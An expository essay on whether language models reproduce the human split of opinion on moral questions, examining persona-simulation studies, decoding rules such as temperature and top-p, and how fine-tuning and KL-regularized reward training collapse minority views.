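Surveys reduce an opinion to one choice from a short list. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared models with what people wrote in conversation. They took dialogues from Reddit, two collections of chatbot conversations and two sets of conversations about tasks such as planning a trip. Seven base models and their post-trained versions each wrote the next turn in place of the human speaker.

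The researchers compared each model's loss on the human turns with its entropy on turns it generated, much as Cao and colleagues did with longer texts. A model that has narrowed to a few responses will have low entropy and high loss.

For Reddit, the base version of Qwen2.5 14B had a loss of 2.56 nats per token on text people wrote and an entropy of 2.80 on text it generated. Post-training raised the loss to 3.47 and lowered the entropy to 1.02, so the model became much worse at predicting human text while growing much more certain about its own.

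Kang and colleagues describe the base models' figures as near parity, which slightly understates the difference. All six base models in their tables had higher entropy than loss, by 0.20 to 0.47 nats on the Reddit conversations and 0.37 to 0.92 nats on the chatbot conversations. So the base models were more varied than people, or at least more erratic. We would expect this from leaked probability and drift, and it is the opposite of a collapse to the majority response.

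The comparison reliably detects overconfidence, but a model that gives 50/50 on every two-sided question would also pass it, whatever people think.

Kang and colleagues also used MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely two collections of texts resemble each other. The software converts each text to a list of numbers representing its content, groups similar texts into clusters, and compares how the human and model texts are spread across them. The score falls if the model misses something people often write or often writes something people don't. Base models with more than 10 billion parameters scored 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit and the chatbot conversations. Their post-trained versions scored 0.50 to 0.90.

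The same base models did worse on task-focused conversations, scoring 0.67 to 0.71 on requests for restaurants and other local services and 0.56 to 0.64 on travel planning. The post-trained version of one model scored 0.75 on the service requests, compared with 0.71 for its base version. These scores aren't fully comparable with the others because the collections were smaller, but they suggest that base models are less reliable when the speaker has a specific goal to keep in mind.

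A model can get a high MAUVE score and still be far off in how often it expresses each moral stance. "Lying to a friend is wrong" and "lying to a friend is fine" have the same subject and nearly the same words, so MAUVE could easily put them in one cluster. If it did, a model could reverse the proportions of the two views without changing its score. Kang and colleagues' results show that base models write with much of the variety of human conversation. Checking whether that variety includes moral disagreement in the right proportions would require labeling the stances.

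### Moral foundations inside base models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched base models for the five moral concerns in Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. If training had merged all moral views into one scale from bad to good, a network might not represent these concerns separately.

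The researchers gave each model about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and recorded its hidden state at the end of each. To get a direction for loyalty, for example, they subtracted the average state for other scenarios from the average state for scenarios about loyalty. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, measuring how far each post's hidden state lay along the matching direction.

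In all seven base models, each of the five directions distinguished posts about its moral foundation from baseline posts about mere breaches of convention. Some of the separations were slight. The researchers report only that a post on the relevant foundation outscored a baseline post more than 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. They also chose the layer of each network where the separation was largest, which biases the result upward. The directions were already present after pretraining, and post-training strengthened some and weakened others.

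Yu and colleagues then added the directions to the models' hidden states while the models answered a questionnaire about moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding more of a foundation's direction steadily raised the importance the model's answers gave to that foundation. The directions therefore affect what a model writes, at least when researchers increase them artificially.

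This is evidence against the most literal version of averaging, in which different moral concerns become indistinguishable inside the network. It doesn't show how often a model expresses each view. A network has to recognise that a post is about loyalty to predict its text, whether the post praises loyalty or mocks it. A model that answered "wrong" 99% of the time could have the same five directions as one that split its answers 60/40.

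Models can describe a distribution that they fail to produce. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a post-trained model, on 100 Pew questions. When they asked it for the percentages directly, its estimates were 0.22 away from the survey results. When they asked it to answer as 100 different people and tallied the answers, the distance was 0.46. The post-trained models in the Pew comparison on inequality showed the same pattern, so post-training had preserved their ability to describe public disagreement better than their tendency to reproduce it.

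### Moral questions and larger models

Few of these comparisons involve plainly moral questions. Grief-Albert and colleagues used questions about the economy, and Xu and colleagues included abortion and the death penalty but tested no base models. People may write differently about moral questions than about taxes or wages. For instance, they might write about abortion mostly when they feel strongly, which would make strong views on both sides more common in the corpus than among the public.

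A survey's format can also hide compromise views. In the court cases, a model had to support or oppose the ruling. In the Pew comparison, base models answered freely, but the judge had to fit answers like "it depends" into one of four options or discard them. The discarded answers, about a fifth of the total, might include some of the most relevant compromises. Because the researchers collected free text, they could sort the answers again with a category for mixed views.

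Reading probabilities for the option letters directly would avoid the judge, but models often favour a letter or position regardless of what it stands for. Grief-Albert and colleagues tried this method on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The base models were closer to the public than the post-trained ones at every size. Yet the 14-billion-parameter base model was nearly as far off as a uniform guess and did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one, possibly because it had stronger position preferences.

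The other large gap is model size. The survey comparison stopped at 32 billion parameters because developers don't release the base versions of their strongest models. A frontier base model might fit its training text more closely, but nobody outside the companies can check.

Researchers could run a closer test on morality with an open model such as Olmo 3, whose developers have published both the base model and its corpus. They could pick one moral question, count the verdicts in the documents that discuss it, and sample the base model's answers to the same question, with compromises as a separate category. The prompt would need to resemble the documents they counted, because a model that matches its corpus may give different answers when continuing an interview than when continuing a forum thread.

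## How greedy decoding, temperature and truncation choose a stance

Even when a base model's probabilities match its corpus, its output may not, because most decoding rules other than plain sampling favour likely tokens. Such a rule can increase the majority view's share of the output or remove a minority view entirely. If the majority view's probability is split among more phrasings, the rule can even make the minority's answer the most common one.

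### Temperature

Software applies a temperature, T, by dividing every logit by T before the softmax. Trauger and Tewari show that this is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

new qᵢ = qᵢ^(1/T) / Σ qⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model splits 60/40 on whether it is acceptable to lie to spare a friend's feelings, squaring gives 0.36 and 0.16. Dividing each by their total, 0.52, gives 69% and 31%.

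| Decoding rule | "wrong" | "permissible" | Cross-entropy on the authors' answers (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 55% | 45% | 0.678 |
| T = 1 (plain sampling) | 60% | 40% | 0.673 |
| T = 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.692 |
| T = 0.25 | 84% | 16% | 0.829 |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | infinite |

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, is the limit as T approaches zero.

A low temperature reduces a minority view's share proportionally more when that view is already uncommon. Temperature T raises the odds between two views to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5, a 60/40 split's odds of 1.5 to 1 become 2.25 to 1, and the minority loses less than a quarter of its share. A 90/10 split's odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, and the minority falls from 10% to 1.2%.

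### Top-k and top-p

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that temperature never reduces a token's probability to zero. Truncation sets some probabilities to zero. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the rest and rescales what remains. If a question has three one-word verdicts, k = 2 always removes the least common one. Setting k = 40 would probably keep all three, but it would also keep 39 poor candidates after "The capital of France is".

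Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of tokens it keeps varies with the context. It keeps a token only if the probabilities of the tokens ranked above it add up to less than p.

Suppose the verdicts on some lie are 55% "wrong", 36% "permissible" and 9% "depends". With p = 0.9, top-p drops "depends" because the two most common verdicts already add up to 91%. After rescaling, the output is about 60% "wrong" and 40% "permissible", so the samples don't show that 9% of authors hedged.

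Top-p doesn't always remove a stance with 9% probability. If the split were 50/30/9/6/5, the verdicts ranked above the 9% one would add up to only 80%, so top-p would keep it. Hewitt and colleagues show that top-p can delete any word with a probability of up to 1 − p, depending on the probabilities of the other words, which is a high limit for a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

Developers often combine temperature with top-p truncation, and by convention the software applies the temperature first. If two views are split 80/20, top-p alone with p = 0.9 would keep both. But a temperature of T = 0.5 first changes the split to 94/6, and top-p then removes the 6% view. With these settings, top-p removes any minority view that is expressed in one word and starts at 25% or less.

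Aboulalaâ reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, documents a temperature of 0.6 and a p of 0.95. By the same arithmetic, when a model chooses between two single-token verdicts, those settings would delete a minority of up to about 14%.

### When one stance has several wordings

All these rules act on tokens without grouping them by the stance they express, so the results depend on how people phrase their views.

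Suppose the question is "Is it all right to lie to spare a friend's feelings?" The 40% of writers who think it permissible all begin with "Yes". The 60% who think it wrong begin with "No" (25% of all writers), "Never" (20%) or "Absolutely not" (15%). "Yes" is therefore the most common first word.

| Decoding rule | Permissible ("Yes") | Wrong (the other three together) |
|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 32% | 68% |
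| Plain sampling | 40% | 60% |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 47% | 53% |
| T = 0.5 | 56% | 44% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 62% | 38% |
| T = 0.25 | 81% | 19% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

Setting T = 0.5 squares the four probabilities, giving 0.16, 0.0625, 0.04 and 0.0225, and then divides each by their total, 0.285. This moderate-looking temperature raises "Yes" from a 40% minority to a 56% majority. Greedy decoding picks "Yes", the answer that permits the lie, on every run.

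If a stance has a total share s, divided equally among n first words, its weight before rescaling is

n × (s/n)^(1/T)

At T = 0.5 the stance's weight is s²/n, so doubling the number of wordings halves it. At T = 1 the n cancels, so the number of wordings doesn't affect plain sampling. Above T = 1 the bias favours the side with more wordings.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem in multiple-choice tests in *Surface Form Competition*. In one example, the question is what someone should use to submerge himself in water, and "whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option listed. But a language model also gives probability to "bathtub" and other good unlisted answers, which can leave "whirlpool bath" with less probability than "puddle". They warn that scoring answers by raw probability favours those with fewer paraphrases.

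They correct for this by dividing each answer's probability by the probability it would have after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is", so that an uncommon phrase isn't penalised for being uncommon. This improved accuracy on most of their tests, but it wouldn't be suitable for measuring a stance split, because the adjusted scores no longer reflect how often people give each answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines a more direct correction, which adds up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning and picks the most probable meaning. For the question about the lie, that would give 60% for "wrong". However, someone has to decide which wordings belong together, and nobody can list them all for long answers.

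It isn't clear which moral views this effect would hurt most. People who qualify their verdicts may need more varied language than people who simply say yes or no, so low temperatures could favour blunt answers. But "it depends" is also a stock phrase, so low temperatures might favour some qualified answers too.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole answers

Wording also matters after the first token. Suppose 60% of authors answer a question with "wrong" and 40% with "permissible", and every author then adds a reason. The "permissible" authors all give the same reason in the same words. The "wrong" authors divide equally among six reasons, so each of their texts has a probability of 10%.

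At a temperature of 0.5, the model still begins with "wrong" 69% of the time, because the formula for the first token doesn't include the reasons that come later. If the software could square the probabilities of complete texts instead, the "permissible" text would have a weight of 0.4², or 0.16, and the six "wrong" texts would have a combined weight of 6 × 0.1², or 0.06. "Permissible" would then come up 73% of the time.

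Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that sampling at a low temperature differs from sharpening the distribution over complete texts. They call the sharpened distribution the power distribution, and call it a common misconception that a low temperature samples from it. In their two-token example, sharpening complete texts favours the opening with one probable continuation, while a low temperature favours the opening with two less probable ones. The probabilities in the example add up to only 0.9, but this doesn't affect the comparison. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) has a similar example, in which answers with an uncertain opening come up 31% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 21% when sharpening applies to whole answers.

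"The model's most likely answer" can therefore mean either the most common stance, which here is "wrong", or the most probable text, which calls the lie permissible. Beam search, a method that keeps several partial texts and extends the best of them, looks for the most probable text and would tend to find the minority's stock reply. Sampling from the power distribution is harder than using a low temperature because it requires comparing many continuations. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that the available methods don't sample from it accurately with realistic amounts of computation.

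### Reproducing the authors or giving one best answer

What counts as a decoding mistake depends on what the text is for. Trauger and Tewari analyse two goals, assuming the model's next-token probabilities are exactly right. They measure the cross-entropy of the decoded texts when the goal is to imitate the source, and count how often the decoded text, or a short stretch of it, differs from the source text when the goal is to give one correct answer.

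Plain sampling, at temperature 1, is optimal for imitating any source because it keeps the writers' split on a moral question. Any other temperature is optimal only when the source is uniform or completely predictable. Changing the temperature therefore preserves unanimity or an exact 50/50 split between two words, but not a 60/40 split. As the temperature T falls, the loss on an uneven split eventually grows in proportion to 1/T. For the 60/40 split, each unit increase in 1/T then adds about 0.16 nats.

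A deterministic rule, such as greedy decoding or beam search, produces the same text every time for a given prompt. If people write different responses to that prompt, the rule gives some of them zero probability, so its cross-entropy is infinite. On the question about the lie, greedy decoding gives zero probability to "permissible", the answer that forty authors gave. Trauger and Tewari leave top-k and top-p for future work, but the same argument applies to truncation whenever it removes text that an author wrote.

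The ranking reverses if the goal is instead to predict the verdict of one author picked at random from the 100. Always answering "wrong" is right 60% of the time, while sampling at 60/40 is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Trauger and Tewari prove that any rule with a chance of giving a worse answer is suboptimal.

Greedy decoding finds the best guess when the verdict is a single token. For longer answers, no polynomial-time rule (one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the answer's length) finds the best text for every distribution. The proof uses a source in which all tokens are equally probable, so checking some texts doesn't reveal whether a better one remains. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token answers.

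That is a worst case, and real language is far more predictable. To see how often the problem arises, Trauger and Tewari simulated random sources with up to eight symbols and sequences of up to eight steps. Even for short sequences from strongly peaked sources, rules that look a few tokens ahead missed the best output about 10% of the time, and looking further ahead wasn't guaranteed to help. A greedily decoded essay on a moral question therefore isn't guaranteed to be the most probable essay the model could have written, and even the most probable essay might not express the most common view.

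### How one token can redirect an answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured how much a model's answer depends on individual tokens. They had GPT-3.5, a post-trained OpenAI model, write one answer to each of 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At every position in each answer, they tried up to ten alternative tokens that the model had given a probability of at least 5%. They then had the model finish the answer 30 times from each alternative.

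A second language model extracted the final answer from every completion. Bigelow and colleagues weighted these answers by their probabilities to estimate, at each position, how likely the original model was to end with each one. They then used a statistical test to look for sudden changes in these estimates. The procedure used about a million tokens per question, which explains the small number of questions.

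On one question, the model was most likely to give the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, for about the first 33 tokens. After it wrote "Mia" while listing an intermediate fact, it almost always concluded with Mia Sara. Some tokens that looked trivial also mattered, such as an opening parenthesis in an arithmetic problem, which changed the likely result when the model wrote it instead of "by".

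The test detected at least one sudden change in 63% of answers when the task was to join the last letters of several names, and in 43% of answers on a broad exam of general knowledge. The figure was between 27% and 32% for three other reasoning tasks, 7% for short stories, and zero for a simple puzzle about coin flips.

Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance of finishing an answer without drawing a token that would greatly change the range of outcomes. The average for each of the seven tasks was between 13% and 33%. The story task is closest to a moral question, because the model had to reach one of two given endings and there was no correct answer. Few stories changed course suddenly, but their average chance of avoiding such a token was only 27%, so a story could look stable even when alternatives to its tokens led to different outcomes.

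The experiment involved no moral questions, and GPT-3.5 is now an old model. But the same mechanism should operate wherever an early word is associated with a later verdict, and it is another way greedy decoding can produce the minority verdict. Suppose 60% of texts about the lie open with "Well" and 40% with "Honestly", and that 45% of the first group and 82.5% of the second go on to condemn the lie. Overall, 60% condemn it, as before. Greedy decoding picks "Well", after which "permissible" is the more probable verdict, so the output always calls the lie permissible.

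Lowering the temperature to 0.5 also reduces how often the model condemns the lie, from 60% under plain sampling to 57%. In the one-word case, the same temperature raised the majority to 69%. The same temperature can therefore strengthen or weaken the majority stance, even when the overall split is the same.

### Ambiguous sentences

The best direct measurement of how sharpening affects a less common reading comes from grammar. In *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, Aina and Linzen (2021) used sentence openings such as "The employees understood the contract". Here "the contract" may be the object of "understood", as in "understood the contract very well", or the subject of a new clause, as in "understood the contract would be changed".

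Two small base models, GPT-2 and an LSTM, completed 20 such openings, 100 times each, and a parser classified the results. The table shows how often the completions used the rarer reading, in which a new clause begins.

| Decoding rule | LSTM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 19% | 27% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 18% | 24% |
| Top-p, p = 0.75 | 15% | 23% |
| Top-p, p = 0.6 | 15% | 22% |
| T = 0.9 | 18% | 24% |
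| T = 0.75 | 15% | 24% |
| T = 0.6 | 14% | 23% |
| Beam search | 10% | 25% |

Tighter truncation and lower temperatures both made the rarer reading less common. With 2,000 completions per setting, the fall from 27% to 22% is too large to be chance, though one-point differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

Lowering the temperature also had less effect than the formula suggests for a single choice. A temperature of 0.6 should reduce a 27% option to about 16%, but GPT-2's share only fell to 23%. One likely reason is that the 27% is an average over different openings. Some openings favoured the new clause, and sharpening would make it more common after those. Another is that each reading can begin with many different words. The beam search figures fit the first explanation. Beam search gives one completion per opening, so 25% means that it chose the new clause for five of the 20 openings.

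If a model leans towards leniency on some moral questions and severity on others, a low temperature could make its answers to each question more one-sided while hardly changing the overall share of lenient answers. A researcher who reported only that share would miss most of the change.

### Why most answers keep one voice

Plain sampling makes a new random draw for every token, but an answer rarely condemns a lie in one sentence and excuses it in the next, because each draw depends on the earlier words, which are evidence of who is writing. Aina and Linzen found a strong effect of earlier words on grammar. When they added "that" before "the contract", which rules out the more common reading, both models used the new-clause reading almost every time.

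An answer can still change direction. Suppose that after each sentence condemning the lie there is a 2% chance that the next one opens with "However" and goes on to defend it. Over 20 sentences, the chance of at least one such turn is 33%. At a temperature of 0.5, the 2% falls to about 0.04%, and the chance over 20 sentences is below 1%. At 1.5 it rises to about 7% per sentence, and the chance over the whole answer is 76%. Top-p at 0.9 would delete the turn completely. (These figures treat each sentence opening as a choice between two tokens.)

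A low temperature therefore affects which side an answer takes and also makes the answer less likely to consider the other side. Some of the turns toward the other side that it removes are accidents of the kind that build up in long texts. It also removes turns that a thoughtful author would have written, because the temperature formula does not distinguish between the two.

The voice should also change when the document has more than one author. A base model continuing a forum thread may finish a post that condemns lying and start a reply by someone who disagrees, because the post is much weaker evidence about the next writer's views than about its own writer's.

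Occasionally a model mixes two readings instead of switching between them. When Aina and Linzen used plain sampling to have GPT-2 complete openings like "As the couple danced the tango began", about 25% of the completions treated a phrase like "the tango" as both the object of the first verb and the subject of the second, as in "As the couple danced the tango began, the paparazzi swooned." Nobody has shown that moral views blend in this way, but if they did, the model would produce sentences that no author on either side would write.

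### Reliability and variety

Developers have good reasons for not using plain sampling. For example, truncation can remove leaked probability, which Hewitt and colleagues regard as noise added to the true distribution. On that view, a truncated model may be closer to what people write than an untruncated one, even though truncation makes its cross-entropy infinite.

When a question has a correct answer, variety can also be a sign of error. *p-less Sampling* (2025) compared decoding rules on QASC, a set of science questions. Up to a temperature of 1, all the rules had diversity scores between 0.62 and 0.64. At a temperature of 2, top-p's diversity score reached 1.00, but answers became less accurate as diversity rose. Karan and Du's results also suggest this. By sampling approximately from the power distribution, they brought base models' scores in mathematics, coding and science close to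 those of models trained by reward, without any further training.

These arguments are weaker for contested moral questions, because an uncommon verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. Consistency still has some value. Two people who ask the same question under greedy decoding get the same answer, provided the software introduces no other randomness. If that answer is the majority's, it also agrees with more people, on average, than a sampled one would. But people who disagree with it never see their own view, and readers can't tell a 51/49 split from a 99/1 split.

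Much of this loss is avoidable, because truncation can remove noise without removing every minority view. Hewitt and colleagues propose η-sampling, which deletes a word only if its probability is below both a small fixed threshold and a threshold that depends on the entropy. With the fixed threshold at about 0.0009, as they suggest, η-sampling would keep "depends", the answer 9% gave in the earlier example, and any other one-word verdict there with a share above roughly one in 1,100. It would still delete a verdict that only one person in 10,000 gave. In their tests, people found long documents written with η-sampling more plausible than those written with top-p.

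Raising the temperature is a poor way to bring back views that a model has almost lost, because it also makes irrelevant tokens more likely. Suppose later training has turned a 60/40 split into 98/2. Restoring the original odds would require a temperature of about 9.6. If each of 50,000 irrelevant tokens has a probability of one in a billion at T = 1, together they make up 0.005% of the output. At T = 9.6, they make up more than 99.9%.

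Studies of simulated opinions show a milder form of this problem. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), higher temperatures made models' answers to survey questions more varied but also produced more invalid ones. The researchers instructed Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, to play different kinds of people, but its answers varied less than those of the real respondents even at high temperatures.

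*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared models' book reviews with people's. Telling a model to write as different personas covered more of the topics that human reviewers raised, and in proportions closer to theirs, than increasing the temperature did. This makes sense because a persona changes the context, and therefore the probability the model assigns to each view, while temperature only rescales the existing probabilities.

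### What current products allow

Users of chat products generally can't tell which decoding rule produced an answer. Aboulalaâ notes that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't disclose those products' settings. For developers who build on the models, all three companies set the default temperature to 1.0, and several recent models no longer accept any other value.

Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k when they use Claude Fable 5.2. The Amazon Web Services page *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only permitted temperature for that earlier model and 0.99 as the lowest permitted top-p. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a developer quotes an error message rejecting a temperature of 0.2 for a GPT-5 model. Google still lets developers change the temperature for Gemini 3, but its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends 1.0 and warns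 that lower values may cause repetition or worse reasoning.

Researchers can't run greedy decoding on some of the strongest models, so they have to sample many answers to learn how those models split on a question. Top-p sampling with p set to 0.99 would still remove a one-word verdict with a probability below 1%, but it would keep most minority verdicts.

Many of these models also reason in writing before they answer, often where the user can't see it. Sampling may then settle a moral verdict during the hidden reasoning, and the final answer may look certain because it follows from a conclusion already reached. At temperature 1 with little truncation, the verdicts users see over many runs appear at rates close to the probabilities the model gives them. Those probabilities may no longer resemble the split in the corpus, depending on how post-training changed them.

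## How fine-tuning and reward training change the split

Developers usually begin post-training with more cross-entropy training, this time on example requests with good answers. The loss is the same one that preserves a 60/40 split of opinion during pretraining, but the data now usually contains one approved answer to each request, rather than whatever people wrote on the web.

### One approved answer per question

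Suppose a base model asked about lying to spare a friend's feelings gives "wrong" a probability of 60% and "permissible" 40%, and is then fine-tuned with "wrong" as the only approved answer. Each repetition raises the logit for "wrong" and lowers the logit for "permissible". In pretraining, the texts of the forty authors who wrote "permissible" pushed the logits the other way, but the fine-tuning data has no such texts. The loss therefore falls from 0.51 towards zero as the probability of "wrong" rises towards 100%. Dierking and colleagues state the general result that a model that can output any probabilities has its lowest loss when it gives the approved answer a probability of one.

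Cross-entropy therefore protects only the variety that its data contains.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, trained models on varied answers instead. They collected more than 90 tasks with no single right answer, such as predicting how a particular person fills in a survey or drawing numbers from a random distribution. Each training text described a task and then listed several answers in random order, and they computed the loss only on the answers. The model minimizes its expected loss on the first answer by predicting the whole distribution of answers. For later answers, it can also use the earlier ones as evidence about the person or source.

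The Spectrum Tuning experiments started from three base models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on seven datasets from sources not used in training. The measure of distance from the true distribution was Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that is zero for a perfect match. Spectrum Tuning brought the models closer to the true distribution than their base versions in 10 of 21 comparisons, made no significant difference in 10, and moved them further away in one. The average divergence was 0.069, compared with 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions.

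The paper reports that instruction tuning increased the divergence on every task. Its figures show one exception, in which Llama 3.1 got better at predicting draws from an urn. The divergence increased in the other 20 comparisons.

A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the data. Sorensen and colleagues trained two sets of models with the same loss, each on 3,900 texts in the same format. The first set used texts from their varied tasks, and the second used texts from ordinary tests of ability, which mostly have one correct answer. The average divergence was 0.086 for the first set and 0.111 for the second. However, the tasks differed in subject as well as in the variety of their answers.

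Instruction tuning also made the models worse at adapting to examples in the prompt. Across 76 comparisons on the varied tasks, it significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Spectrum Tuning models generally scored below the instruction-tuned ones on those ordinary tests. Sorensen and colleagues think that giving the best single answer and matching a distribution might conflict so deeply that developers will need a separate model for each. None of the seven test datasets was specifically about morality.

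### The optimum of reward training

In the reward stage of post-training, a reward function scores the model's answers. If training aims only for a high average score, the best possible model always produces the highest-scoring text. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this happens even if the scores capture human preferences perfectly.

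To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let b(y) be the starting model's probability for answer y, π(y) the trained model's, and r(y) the reward. Training then maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π‖b)

A larger β weakens the penalty. The best possible model is

π*(y) = b(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, put π* into the KL divergence:

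KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖b) − β × average reward + ln Z

The right-hand side is −β times the objective, plus a constant, so the objective is highest when KL(π‖π*) is zero, that is, when π equals π*.

Suppose the starting model gives "permissible" a probability of 40% and "wrong" 60%, and "permissible" earns one more point of reward than "wrong". At β = 1, the weights are 0.4 × e ≈ 1.09 for "permissible" and 0.6 for "wrong", so "permissible" rises to 64%. At β = 3, it rises to 93%. If the two verdicts earn the same reward, the split stays at 40/60 for any β.

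Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. At β = 1, a one-point reward advantage shifts the split as much as an opening phrase that the "permissible" authors use 2.7 times as often as the others. Developers can make β as large as they like, whereas the supply of such phrases is limited.

Reward training usually starts from a model already fine-tuned on approved answers. If fine-tuning reduced the probability of "permissible" to one in a million, equal rewards would keep it there.

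### Collapse and the direction of the penalty

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the training objective itself causes the loss of variety, rather than the "mode-seeking" direction of the usual reverse KL penalty. Under common settings, the best possible model for that objective concentrates on one kind of high-reward answer, so even a perfect optimiser would collapse.

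The first version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), shows that a small difference in reward can make one answer dominate. If two answers start out equally probable and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better answer becomes about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other at a commonly used setting, which corresponds to β = 1,000 in the formula for π*.

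The paper also derives the optimum for a forward KL penalty, KL(b‖π):

π(y) = b(y) / [β × (Λ − r(y))]

Λ is a number larger than the highest reward, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applied to the same example, the two penalties give "permissible" these shares:

| β | Usual (reverse) penalty | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 63% |
| 3 | 93% | 83% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 94% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 99.4% |

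Both penalties lead to collapse, which supports the paper's argument, but the direction of the penalty affects how fast it happens. With a forward penalty, the losing stance's share shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/β, so at β = 100 it would still appear in about six of every 1,000 answers. With the usual penalty, its share shrinks exponentially and effectively disappears.

GX-Chen and colleagues also treat equal rewards as a cause of low diversity, because training then never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. This is a drawback in mathematics, where a rare proof may be as good as the usual one, but it is the right behaviour for a model meant to reflect how many people hold each view.

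Their remedy changes the rewards so that every answer above a quality threshold ends up equally probable. This would restore a neglected view, but not the original split between views. Two acceptable one-word verdicts would go to 50/50, however often people wrote each one. The method also equalises answers, not stances, so a stance with three acceptable wordings would end up three times as common as a stance with one.

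### From people's comparisons to a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which one they prefer. The standard method assumes the Bradley–Terry formula:

share who prefer a to b = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

If 60% of annotators prefer "wrong" to "permissible", the best-fitting reward model gives "wrong" a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Reward training at β = 1 then takes a 60/40 model to 69/31, the same change as a temperature of 0.5. At β = 10, the optimisation takes the model to 99/1, even though the reward model correctly fits the 60% majority.

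With more than two answers, the reward model also has to combine conflicting rankings into one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

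Suppose A and B are flat verdicts and C is a compromise. From best to worst, 60% of annotators rank them A, C, B, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone would rate their favourite 1, C 0.7 and their least favourite 0. An answer's Borda total is the sum of the shares of annotators who prefer it to each of the other answers. For example, 60% prefer A to C and 60% prefer A to B, so A's total is 1.2.

| Answer | Rating by the 60% | Rating by the 40% | Mean rating | Borda total |
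|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C (compromise) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The compromise, C, has the highest mean rating, but the majority's verdict, A, has the highest Borda total. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these comparisons gives rewards of about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. If the starting model splits 50/30/20 between A, B and C, and β is 50, training on the fitted rewards gives A more than 99.99% of the probability, while training on the mean ratings gives C 98%.

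During reward training, averaging opinions can make a compromise the model's standard answer. This happens when developers collect ratings and average them, as ordinary least-squares regression does. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that developers can't always recover the order of the mean ratings from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't record how strongly anyone feels. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, although the students who need it lose far more than the others gain.

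However, Borda counts don't always favour the majority. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rule tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and that the result depends on which answers the annotators see. Adding a fourth answer, D, a clumsier version of C that everyone ranks just below it, raises C's total to 2.0, because C wins every comparison with D. A's total rises only to 1.8, because the 40% still rank it last. The compromise is now ahead, though nobody has changed their mind. If annotators mostly compare drafts from a model that hedges a lot, the better hedges could rank highest for this reason.

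Annotators could also change the result on purpose. With only A, B and C, the 40% could pretend to prefer C to B. This would raise C's total to 1.4, so C would beat A. They would prefer that result because they rate A at 0.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. Under that rule, A wins with or without D, because 60% prefer it to every other answer.

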